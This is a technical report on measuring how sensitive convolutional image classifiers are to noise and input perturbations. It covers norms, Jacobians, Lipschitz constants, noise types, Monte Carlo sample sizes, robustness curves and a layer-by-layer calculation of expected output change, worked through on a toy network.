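# Measuring how sensitive convolutional networks are to input changes and noise

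## Convolutional networks, input perturbations and sensitivity

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a type of neural network used mainly on images. A CNN that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Sensor noise, file compression or a deliberate edit too faint for a person to see can change the pixel values and therefore the scores. The highest-scoring class usually stays the same, but sometimes it changes.

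Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Robustness is narrower and means how well the network keeps its correct classification under such changes. Measuring either helps an engineer choose between two networks of similar accuracy, and Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2020) propose this as one use of their measurements in *Computation of CNN's Sensitivity to Input Perturbation*. The paper starts by noting that CNNs are reputed to be nearly unaffected by small shifts and deformations of an image, yet intense noise visibly changes their outputs.

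### What a CNN computes

Most layers of a neural network begin by multiplying the input, written as a vector, by a matrix of weights and adding a vector of constants (the biases). In a fully connected layer, every entry of the matrix can take its own value. Such a layer does not use the layout of an image, in which neighbouring pixels are related. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe convolution as a linear map that preserves this layout. Each output depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights apply at every location. A small grid of weights, called the filter or kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

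Writing a convolution as a matrix is more useful for studying sensitivity. Dumoulin and Visin give the example of a 3 × 3 filter sliding over a 4 × 4 image. The filter fits in four positions, so if the image is unrolled into 16 numbers, the layer is a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Of its 64 entries, 28 are zero and the other 36 are four copies of each of the nine filter weights.

Write W for such a matrix, b for the biases, x for the image and δ for a change to the image. The layer's output then changes by

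W(x + δ) + b − (Wx + b) = Wδ.

The change in a convolution's output depends on the change in its input, but not on the original image or the biases. If a CNN consisted only of convolutions, its response to a given change would be the same for every image and could be measured with simple linear algebra.

This no longer holds once there are nonlinear steps between the convolutions. The most common is ReLU, which replaces each value y, called the unit's pre-activation, with max(0, y). A unit with a negative pre-activation outputs zero unless a change is large enough to bring it above zero, while a unit with a positive pre-activation passes small changes on in full. Which changes get through therefore depends on the image. Many CNNs also contain pooling layers, which shrink the data by replacing each small patch with its average or maximum. Average pooling is linear. Max pooling passes on only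 changes to the largest entry in the patch, until another entry overtakes it. Pooling is also one source of CNNs' reputation for insensitivity, since, as Dumoulin and Visin note, it makes the output invariant to small translations of the input.

After several rounds of this, a final linear layer produces the logits, the raw scores for the classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one without changing their order, so the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

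A toy network small enough to work by hand will serve as the example for the methods that follow. It has three pixels x1, x2, x3 and one filter, (2, −1), which fits in two positions and gives two pre-activations:

y1 = 2·x1 − x2
y2 = 2·x2 − x3

There are no biases and no pooling. ReLU follows, and then a last layer whose two logits are 2·ReLU(y1) for the correct class and ReLU(y2) for the other. The quantity of interest is their difference:

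f = 2·ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2)

At the image x = (1, 1, 0.5), the pre-activations are y = (1, 1.5), so the margin in favor of the correct class is f = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a change δ added to the input, so that the network receives x + δ in place of x. Chance may draw it, in which case it is noise, or somebody may choose it on purpose. Either way, a statement about sensitivity means little until it says how big δ is, and there is more than one reasonable way to measure that. Two norms (measures of a vector's length) dominate the literature:

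- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the entries, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ1² + δ2² + …), which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δi|.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the L-infinity norm by how computers store images. Many digital images keep 8 bits per pixel and so discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If no entry of a perturbation δ exceeds that precision, a classifier should treat the image x and the perturbed image x + δ the same way.

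The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, shifting every number by 1/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.004. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change for which both norms are exactly 1. The faint change across the whole image is therefore larger by the L2 norm but 255 times smaller by the L-infinity norm. Both norms of the same change are 255 times larger in software that stores pixels from 0 to 255. Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a finely striped image sideways by one pixel hardly alters its look, but it can change nearly every number by a large amount.

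### Margin and Jacobian

The logits contain more information than the classification needs. Adding 3 to every logit changes the output vector but not the ranking or the softmax probabilities. It also leaves the margin unchanged, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The classification is correct when the margin is positive. With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits, as with f in the toy network. Below, z(x) is the vector of logits at image x, and f(x) is the margin.

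The Jacobian links small input changes to output changes. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input: in the notation of *DSRNA* (2020), a paper on automated search for robust network designs, the entry in row k and column j is J_kj = ∂f_k/∂x_j, where f_k is the k-th output. The margin is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row, the gradient. The matrix comes out of a Taylor expansion, as *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) sets out. For the logits,

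z(x + δ) = z(x) + J(x)δ + higher-order terms,

and for small enough δ the higher-order terms are negligible. J(x) then does the job that W did for a single convolution, except that it varies from image to image. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and average pooling the formula is even exact, with no higher-order terms, as long as δ does not push any pre-activation across zero.

Some researchers measure a network's sensitivity by the norm of its Jacobian, which is a single number. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) uses this measure in a large set of experiments and finds that networks with a smaller Jacobian norm consistently did better on data outside their training set. ReLU networks also tended to be less sensitive than networks whose units level off at a ceiling, which is counterintuitive because ReLU can output arbitrarily large values.

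### Four questions under one name

"Sensitivity" or "robustness" in a paper may refer to any of four different measurements. Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly.

| Question | What the analyst must fix first | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output move on average? | a distribution for δ | the expected value of ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ |
| How far can it move at most? | a norm and a size limit ε | the maximum of ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
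| How small a change alters the classification? | a norm | the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≤ 0 |
| How often does noise alter the classification? | a distribution for δ | the probability that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 |

The smallest change that alters the classification is called the minimal perturbation. The probability in the last row is one minus the probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that the classification stays correct. In the first two rows, an analyst can replace the logits with the margin, which is the natural choice for the toy network.

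These quantities can rank the sensitivity of two networks differently. Multiplying the weights and biases of any CNN's last layer by ten makes every logit ten times larger, so the average and largest output changes also grow tenfold. The sign of the margin does not change for any input, so every classification stays the same, as do the minimal perturbation and the misclassification probability. Comparing raw output changes between two networks is therefore risky unless their logits are on a similar scale.

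Average and maximum sensitivity can also differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why, using a single linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m. If each input can change by at most ε, the unit's output can rise by up to ε·m·n, which happens when every input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight. With 150,528 inputs, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the increase is about 5.9, even though 1/255 is the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Zero-mean noise is not aligned with the weights in this way, so its contributions mostly cancel.

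The questions about chance came first. Yeung, Cloete and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, trace the field to the 1960s, when the engineer Bernard Widrow investigated how often imprecise weights cause a misclassification. Work on multilayer perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers, picked up around 1990, and much of it was motivated by imperfect hardware. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, derived an approximate probability that an output unit errs when its network's weights are off by a given percentage. This probability grows with the number of layers but barely depends on their width once they have about a hundred units. Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, derived the variance of the output error when inputs and weights both carry random errors. Hashem (1992),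 in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, computed first and second derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. *Input Noise Immunity of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1994) addresses the fourth question in nearly its modern form, deriving the probability that a noisy input leads to a misclassification without using linear approximations. On handwritten digits, the result was better than the linear version.

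Deliberately chosen perturbations became a central topic in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimiser to search for small input changes that alter a network's answer, and found them reliably. The altered ImageNet photographs were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. They called such inputs adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. Theorists are still studying why this weakness is so common. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*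 (2026) studies CNNs with random weights. One step of its proof shows that a wide layer is very unlikely to shrink a given perturbation by much.

### One image or all of them

All four quantities in the table are local, meaning that each is defined for a single image x. A global measure covers a whole set of inputs, and there are two common ways to compute one.

One way to measure sensitivity beyond a single input is to average over many inputs. Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, first derived formulas for a specific input and then extended the idea to arbitrary inputs. Zeng and Yeung, in *A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation*, took the expectation over all inputs in a continuous interval. For a CNN, researchers usually compute a local measure on each of a few thousand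 test images and report the mean. This mean applies only to images like those in the test set, and it can look acceptable even when a minority of the images are very fragile.

The other way is to take the worst case. The Lipschitz constant of a network over a region is the smallest number K such that

‖z(u) − z(v)‖ ≤ K·‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v in the region.

K is a local measure if the region is a small ball around one image, and a global one if the region is the whole input space. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the global constants of common activation functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, shows how much the choice of region matters. Its global constant is 1/4, which is its slope at zero, where it is steepest. (Earlier papers had reported 1, which is a valid bound but not the smallest.) At an input of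 5 the slope is only about 0.007, so the global constant would overstate the response to a small change there nearly fortyfold.

Some networks have no global constant. Luo and colleagues point to standard self-attention, the core operation of transformer models, which has a finite constant on any ball of finite radius but generally none over all inputs. A CNN built from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling always has a global constant, though it may be far larger than the network's sensitivity near real images.

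### Two meanings of "iterative"

The algorithms that compute these measures often carry the label "iterative", and the word covers two quite different procedures.

One kind of algorithm makes a single pass through the network and carries some quantity from layer to layer. It might start with the variance of the noise on the pixels, use that to compute the variance after the first layer, and so on up to the logits, so a network with eight layers takes eight steps. The "iterative algorithm" of Xiang and colleagues is of this kind, since they define sensitivity first for a neuron, then for a layer, then for the whole network. *Study of Sensitivity to Weight Perturbation for Convolution Neural Network* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) takes the same approach to errors in the weights, and measures their effect by the expected absolute change in output over all possible inputs. Any approximation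 made at one layer feeds into the next, so errors can accumulate over the pass.

In the other, the algorithm repeats the same step on the same problem until the answer stops changing. The 2013 search for adversarial examples worked this way. Luo and colleagues also used such a loop to check their constants, running a standard optimiser to find the input where each activation function is steepest. A loop needs a starting point and a rule for when to stop, and it can settle on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. A search that stops short of the best answer makes the network look more robust than it is. It can only underestimate the largest output change, because any perturbation it finds within the size limit is a real one and a worse one may exist. For the same reason, it can only overestimate the minimal perturbation.

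## Choosing a measure and estimating it by simulation

The simplest way to measure sensitivity is to add random noise to an image, run the network, record what happens to the output, and repeat this a few thousand times. This needs neither kind of iterative algorithm. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to record and what noise to add.

### From the use to the measurement

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives a sensible order of work. ISO (2025) asks an organisation to start from the conditions in which it will use the system, specify the perturbations the system should withstand, and set a threshold before running any test. The system passes if its failure rate is below the threshold. (Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development.) For an image classifier, the steps are roughly these:

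1. State the use: which images come in, what degrades them and what a wrong answer costs.
2. Choose which of the four questions to answer.
3. Specify the noise completely, including the pixel scale and what happens to values that leave the valid range.
4. Fix the threshold.
5. Sample, and report the estimate with an interval.

The intended use usually settles the second step. If a camera on a sorting line only has to pick the right bin, the failure rate is the right measure. If another program uses the scores, for example to decide which images a person should check, the average output change matters even when the top class stays the same. If somebody may alter the images on purpose, simulation is unsuitable, because random draws almost never hit the worst direction and so give poor estimates of the largest output change and the minimal perturbation.

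The choice can also depend on how many labelled images are available, because the average output change needs no labels. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found a rather strong empirical relation between this kind of sensitivity and the variance part of a network's loss, and suggest using sensitivity to compare how well networks generalise. The failure rate can also be measured without labels if robustness is defined, as in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019), as the probability that the noisy image gets the same prediction as the clean one. This definition matches the probabilistic robustness defined earlier on images that the network classifies correctly, but it also counts a network as robust when it repeats the same wrong prediction.

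The draft ISO standard uses different vocabulary from this report. In the standard, "stability" means that the output does not change under a stated perturbation, and "sensitivity" is the ability to keep the output within a stated neighbourhood, so it is a desirable property.

### Four kinds of noise

Each of these is a distribution for the perturbation δ, or for the noisy image as a whole:

- Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel. It arises in amplifiers and detectors, according to *A Comparison for Anti-noise Robustness of Deep Learning Classification Methods* (2021).
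- Uniform noise adds a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. Its standard deviation is a/√3. Rounding pixel values to a limited number of levels produces roughly this kind of error.
- Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a random fraction d of the pixels with pure white or pure black and leaves the rest alone. Sharp disturbances of the signal can cause it.
- Rayleigh noise has the density (r/s²)·exp(−r²/2s²) for r ≥ 0, where s sets the scale. It is the length of a two-dimensional vector whose two entries are Gaussian with standard deviation s. It occurs in radar range images.

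Rayleigh noise is never negative, so adding it brightens the image. Its mean is about 1.25s and its standard deviation about 0.66s. With s = 0.1, it raises every pixel by 0.125 on average. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the brightening, an analyst has to subtract this mean. Magnetic resonance images contain closely related noise, which the software library TorchIO simulates as √((I + n1)² + n2²), where I is the true intensity and n1 and n2 are Gaussian. Where I is zero and the Gaussians have mean zero, this is Rayleigh noise.

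Salt-and-pepper noise also differs in that its effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's value. Salt leaves a white pixel unchanged, while pepper changes it by the full range. In the toy network, turning only the first pixel black moves the margin from 0.5 to −1.5.

### What a noise level of 0.1 means

For the toy network, the effect of Gaussian noise can be worked out exactly enough to serve as a yardstick. As long as both pre-activations stay positive, which at this level they almost always do, the noisy margin is

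f(x + δ) = 0.5 + 4δ1 − 4δ2 + δ3.

If each pixel's noise has standard deviation 0.1, the margin is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1·√(16 + 16 + 1) ≈ 0.574. It is zero or negative with probability Φ(−0.5/0.574) ≈ 0.192, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the network fails on about one noisy copy in five.

That figure is for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale of the toy's pixels, but some software takes the variance instead. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* takes pixels between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation, which is 0.1 by default. SIP Toolbox's *Add noise (Gaussian, etc.) to an image* takes a variance, which is 0.01 by default. These defaults describe the same noise, since 0.1² = 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 255, its standard deviation is 25.5. A user who enters 0.1 as the variance gets a standard deviation of 0.316,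 which doubles the toy network's failure rate to about 0.39.

Uniform noise raises the same problem. If a level of 0.1 means the half-width a, the toy network fails with probability 0.073. If it means the standard deviation, so that a = 0.173, the network fails with probability 0.207, which is close to the Gaussian figure, so the definition of "level" matters far more here than the shape of the distribution.

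For salt-and-pepper noise, the level is usually the total fraction of pixels affected. In MathWorks' documentation, for example, the default density of 0.05 affects about 5% of pixels. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) splits the total equally, so 0.1 means 0.05 salt and 0.05 pepper. The paper describes 0.1 as mild, but its table of levels starts at 0.05, so anyone repeating the experiment can't be sure whether the table gives the total or half of it.

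The effect of normalisation on the noise level is easy to overlook. Many CNNs come with a preprocessing step that subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, so noise added after this step is on the normalised scale. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 added after normalisation corresponds to σ = 0.025 on the original pixels. Two laboratories can therefore both report σ = 0.1 but use noise levels that differ fourfold, if one adds noise before normalisation and the other after.

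Noise can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, and software commonly clips such values to the nearest limit, as PyTorch does by default. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, point out that whenever clipping changes a value, the perturbation that reaches the network is smaller than the stated one. If the toy network's pixels run from 0 to 1, the first two are already at the upper limit, so clipping removes every upward change to them. The failure rate at level 0.1 then falls from 0.192 to about 0.076, although the network itself is unchanged.

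Rauber and Bethge give an exact correction for clipping when perturbations must have a fixed norm. After clipping, each pixel changes by its scaled noise or by its distance to the limit, whichever is smaller. Sorting the pixels by the scale at which they reach the limit therefore gives the required scale without a search. For example, the toy perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has an L2 norm of 0.173, and clipping it leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1), with norm 0.141. Multiplying the original by 1.22 before clipping restores the norm to 0.173, but clipping still changes the perturbation's direction and the distribution of the noise.

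Clipping distorts strong noise the most. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) uses Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 50, 100 and 255 on the 0–255 scale, and notes that clipping destroys much of the signal at high levels. At a standard deviation of 255, about 62% of mid-grey pixels end up pure black or pure white. *SATBench* (2022), a comparison of human and machine object recognition, observes that the result is in effect salt-and-pepper noise. The study cut the contrast of each image to 20% before adding noise, so that fewer values would leave the range. It first checked that the lower contrast had no significant effect on people's accuracy, and a network may need the same check.

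### The scale of the logits

The output also needs a scale. Engineers routinely rescale logits, much as in the earlier example of multiplying a last layer by ten. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident probabilities, multiplies all the logits by one positive number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction. *LiST* (2026) explicitly links this rescaling to sensitivity, since dividing the logits by L/K turns a network with Lipschitz constant L into one with constant K. Rescaling can therefore give a network any positive Lipschitz constant without changing its classifications.

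In the toy network, the last layer's weights go from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10:

| Quantity at noise level 0.1 | Original | Last layer × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without noise | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average absolute change in the margin | 0.458 | 4.58 |
| Average change divided by the clean margin | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Failure rate | 0.192 | 0.192 |

A comparison between networks should use one of the last two rows. The third row works because the scale cancels. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) relies on the same cancellation for its guarantees, because multiplying the outputs by k multiplies both the Lipschitz constant and the gap between classes by k. Over a whole test set, dividing the mean change by the mean margin of the correctly classified images is safer than averaging the individual ratios, since an image with a margin near zero can dominate the average.

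Converting the logits to softmax probabilities does not solve the problem, because the change in probability under noise also depends on the scale. The toy network gives the correct class a probability of 0.62 before the multiplication and 0.993 after it.

### How many samples

A Monte Carlo estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures k divided by the number of noisy copies n. If the true rate is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For the toy network with 1,000 samples, this is

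1.96 × √(0.192 × 0.808 / 1000) ≈ 0.024,

so a typical run might report 0.19 ± 0.024. Halving the interval takes four times as many samples, and narrowing it to ±0.001 takes about 600,000. For the average output change, the standard error is the standard deviation of the recorded changes divided by √n. With 1,000 samples, the toy's average change of 0.458 has an interval of about ±0.021.

This formula is unreliable when failures are rare. With no observed failures it gives 0 ± 0, even though the true rate may not be zero. The usual replacement is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this interval is wider than necessary and that adding a random element gives exactly the intended coverage. Coverage is the share of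 intervals that contain the true rate over many repetitions of the procedure, so 95% coverage does not guarantee that any particular interval contains it.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30, for example when a drug trial finds no side effects. Similarly, a thousand noisy images without an error show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. *CC-Cert* (2021) concludes from a similar calculation that a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 10,000 samples; the rule of three gives about 30,000 at 95% confidence. Rare-event methods, which a later section covers, can estimate much smaller probabilities.

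*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) turns this idea into a certificate. The method draws N noisy inputs and computes the smallest margin among them. If that margin is not negative and N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1), then the misclassification probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation. The required N does not depend on the size of the network or the type of noise. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, it is about 25,000. The binomial argument above needs only about 11,500 for the same guarantee, so the theorem's sample size is sufficient but larger than necessary.

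They used the certificate to search for the largest noise range that a network tolerates, halving the search interval and drawing new samples at each step. On fully connected networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the certified ranges were up to nearly 50 times larger than those from PROVEN, an earlier method that starts from worst-case bounds on the margin. Most of that gain comes from dropping the worst-case bounds. On purely linear classifiers, where those bounds are exact, the two methods gave much more similar ranges.

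In a study of many images, both the choice of images and the noise add random error to the estimate. A hundred images with 1,000 noisy copies each are not equivalent to 100,000 independent samples, because copies of the same image tend to fail together. For a fixed total number of copies, using more images with fewer copies of each gives a better estimate of the average over the whole image population. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* draws only one noisy copy per image at each noise level. This works for estimating the average but cannot identify the fragile images.

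### Robustness curves

One noise level is rarely enough to compare networks. The toy network's failure rate is 0.041 at σ = 0.05, 0.192 at 0.1 and 0.332 at 0.2, but a second network could fail less often at 0.05 and more often at 0.2. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives an example with worst-case perturbations. At size ε, one classifier makes no errors and another is wrong half the time, but at 2ε the first is always wrong and the second is still wrong half the time. Plotting the error against the perturbation size shows such changes. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced these plots for worst-case changes, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that they should be the main tool of robustness evaluation.

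In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) apply the idea to Gaussian noise. They call a network θ-robust at noise level σ if its mean squared error on the noisy test set is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α, and they take the smallest such θ. With α = 0.05, θ is the 95th percentile of the error. They estimate it by Monte Carlo, treating the network as a black box. In each run they add noise to the test set and compute the error, and they then take the 95th percentile of these errors. Their robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ.

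The percentile applies to the error of the whole test set. With independent noise on a thousand images, that error barely varies from one repetition to the next, so θ lies close to the mean and a few very fragile images hardly affect it.

Levene and Harris tested five fully connected networks and no CNNs, though the procedure would work unchanged on a CNN. They raised the noise level σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and multiplied it by each input's standard deviation, so an MNIST pixel that is black in every image receives no noise, and σ = 0.15 does not mean 0.15 on the pixel scale. The MNIST network had three hidden layers and an accuracy of 97.9% on 1,000 test images. Its error doubled at σ = 0.465 when each pixel had a 25% chance of receiving noise, at 0.282 with a 50% chance, at 0.203 with a 75% chance, and at 0.153 when every pixel received noise.

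For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Dividing it by its noise-free value brings the scaling problem back. In the toy network, noise of 0.1 raises the average Brier score from 0.143 to 0.165, or 1.2 times the baseline. Multiplying the last layer by ten leaves every classification unchanged, but the baseline becomes 0.000045 and the noisy average about 0.157, some 3,500 times as high. A confident, accurate network can therefore look fragile by this measure just because its baseline is tiny. Even when doubled by noise, the MNIST network's error is 0.027, a quarter of the heart-disease network's error without noise.

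### A ranking that comes out backwards

To compare the five curves, Levene and Harris fit each with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve with a floor d, a ceiling a, a growth rate b and a point of steepest growth c. They then subtract the floor and divide by the height, which leaves exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))), a curve that always rises towards 1. Their robustness index for a network is the average share of the noise range over which its rescaled curve lies below each of the others, so the best possible index is 1.

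The table lists the results with noise on all numeric inputs. The third column comes from evaluating the fitted curves at σ = 1.

| Network's task | σ at which error doubles | Error at σ = 1, as a multiple of baseline | Fitted ceiling | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 94 | 241.8 | 0.987 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 52 | 93.1 | 0.663 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 0.404 |
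| Heart disease diagnosis | not reached | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.276 |
| MNIST digits | 0.153 | 29 | 31.3 | 0.171 |

The cancer-deaths network ranks as the most robust of the five on the index, but its error doubles at a lower noise level than that of any other network. Relative to its baseline, its error on the fitted curves is the largest of the five at every noise level from 0 to 1. The heart-disease network, whose error never doubles, ranks fourth on the index.

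Dividing by the height causes this. At σ = 0.153, the MNIST network's error has reached 2 times its baseline, and the cancer-deaths network's error 4.2 times. But the MNIST error has risen 4.7% of the way from its floor to its ceiling of 31.3, while the cancer-deaths error has risen only 1.7% of the way to its ceiling of 241.8. The rescaled cancer-deaths curve is therefore lower, and the index rates that network as more robust. The index measures how late each error rises relative to its own eventual maximum, so a higher maximum improves a network's score.

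For the cancer-deaths network, even that maximum is an extrapolation, because the tests stop at σ = 1, where the fitted curve has risen only 39% of the way to it. The network's only input is the calendar year, and Levene and Harris tested it on the same 31 data points they used to train it.

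## Computing the expected output change layer by layer

Xiang and colleagues use formulas to calculate a CNN's average output change in one pass from the pixels to the output, whereas a simulation has to run the network thousands of times. Their method builds on two decades of work on perceptrons, much of it by Xiaoqin Zeng and collaborators, and takes several assumptions from it.

### Neuron, layer, network

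The definition starts with a single neuron. Let X be its inputs, W its weights, b its bias and g its activation function, and let ΔX be the change in its inputs. The neuron's sensitivity is the expected absolute change in its output:

s = E |g(W·(X + ΔX) + b) − g(W·X + b)|

A layer's sensitivity is the list of its neurons' sensitivities, and the network's sensitivity is that of its output layer. Zeng and He (2013), in *Computation of sensitivity of single hidden-layer perceptron to weight perturbation*, use the same three definitions for errors in the weights. They take the absolute value of each output change because positive and negative changes would otherwise cancel in the average.

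In these papers, the expectation E is an average over the inputs X, and also over the noise if the perturbation is random. The worked example below keeps the image fixed and averages only over the noise, so that its results can be compared with the exact value of 0.458 found earlier for the toy network.

In the earlier CNN study by Xiang and colleagues, the errors are in the weights. A weight change of ΔW alters a neuron's weighted sum by W·ΔX + ΔW·(X + ΔX). Every layer then adds its own error, whereas a perturbed image introduces error only at the first layer.

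### What the perceptron papers assumed

Zeng and Yeung (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron to input and weight perturbations*, averaged the output change over all inputs and all weights in an interval, so their result describes an architecture rather than a network with particular weights. They found that sensitivity grows with the perturbation up to a ceiling, which depends on the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. They were surprised that adding layers could lower the sensitivity at first and then made almost no difference. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow had found that the probability of an error rises with depth. The two findings are compatible because a network can make more errors even while its average output change shrinks.

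Zeng and Yeung's 2003 measure holds the weights fixed, so it can compare trained networks. Zeng (2002), in *Output sensitivity of MLPs derived from statistical expectation*, had already proposed using such a measure to select weights for a more robust perceptron.

Averaging over inputs requires an input distribution, which the group's early studies required to be uniform. Zeng and Ng dropped this requirement for single-layer perceptrons. *Computation of Two-Layer Perceptron Networks Sensitivity to Input Perturbation* assumes only that the inputs are independent and identically distributed. This is a strong assumption for images, although the paper calls it weak. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so they are not independent. In MNIST, a corner pixel is nearly always black while a central one is often white, so pixels are not identically distributed either. The CNN study of weight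 errors assumes that the inputs follow a conditional normal distribution.

Zeng and He require the inputs to be independent, but not the hidden neurons, which rarely are because they all depend on the same inputs. They replace the S-shaped activation function with a polynomial, which turns the expectation into a sum of products of powers of the inputs. Because the inputs are independent, each product splits into one-dimensional integrals.

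The same group sometimes defines sensitivity differently. In *Computation of Adalines' sensitivity to weight perturbation*, Zeng, Wang and Zhang define the sensitivity of a single neuron with discrete outputs as the probability of an erroneous output. If the output is either −1 or 1, every error changes it by 2, so the expected absolute change is twice that probability. No such fixed relation holds for the logits of a CNN.

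### One pass through a CNN

The calculation below is a reconstruction for a CNN with ReLU units. Its definitions and layer-by-layer order come from the group's papers, and the formulas for ReLU and pooling are standard results for normal variables. Xiang and colleagues may approximate the ReLU and pooling steps differently.

**Input.** The calculation starts from the mean and variance of each pixel's deviation. It must use both because the mean is not always zero. For example, salt-and-pepper noise of density d changes a black pixel by d/2 on average, with variance d/2 − d²/4.

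**Weighted sum.** If the deviations entering a filter have means μj and variances vj, the deviation of its output has

mean = Σ wj·μj
variance = Σ wj²·vj

The formula for the mean always holds, but the one for the variance requires uncorrelated deviations. Adding independent noise to each pixel guarantees this in the first layer. If the resulting output change is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, its expected absolute value is about s·√(2/π), or 0.80s.

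The central limit theorem justifies the normal shape when many terms of similar size contribute. With uniform noise, the normal formula is close even for two terms. The exact expected change for the toy network's filter is only 5% higher than the formula gives. The formula can be much less accurate for salt-and-pepper noise. At d = 0.05 on a black background, each pixel turns white with probability 0.025, so the output of a 3 × 3 filter stays unchanged 80% of the time. If five of the filter's weights are 1 and four are −1, the expected absolute change is 0.20, but the normal formula gives 0.37.

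**Activation.** For a ReLU unit with pre-activation y and normal noise of standard deviation s, the expected absolute change is

s·(0.798 − φ(y/s)) + y·Φ(−y/s) if y ≥ 0
s·φ(y/s) + y·Φ(y/s) if y < 0

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. This is 0.80s when y is far above zero, 0.40s at zero, and almost nothing far below.

Averaging absolute changes over images can make the estimate for the next layer too small. Suppose a unit is well above zero for half the images and well below for the rest. Its expected absolute change is 0.40s. Dividing this by 0.80 to recover a standard deviation for the next layer gives 0.5s, but the root mean square change is 0.71s. The same underestimate recurs at every such layer. Passing on the mean square instead avoids it.

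**Pooling.** Average pooling is another weighted sum. Averaging four independent deviations of equal size halves the standard deviation, but neighbouring outputs of a convolution share pixels, so they are seldom independent. Max pooling outputs the largest entry. If four entries tie, as they often do in a flat black background, adding independent normal noise raises their maximum by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The output deviation then has a nonzero mean even though the noise has zero mean, and a calculation that tracks only variances misses this shift.

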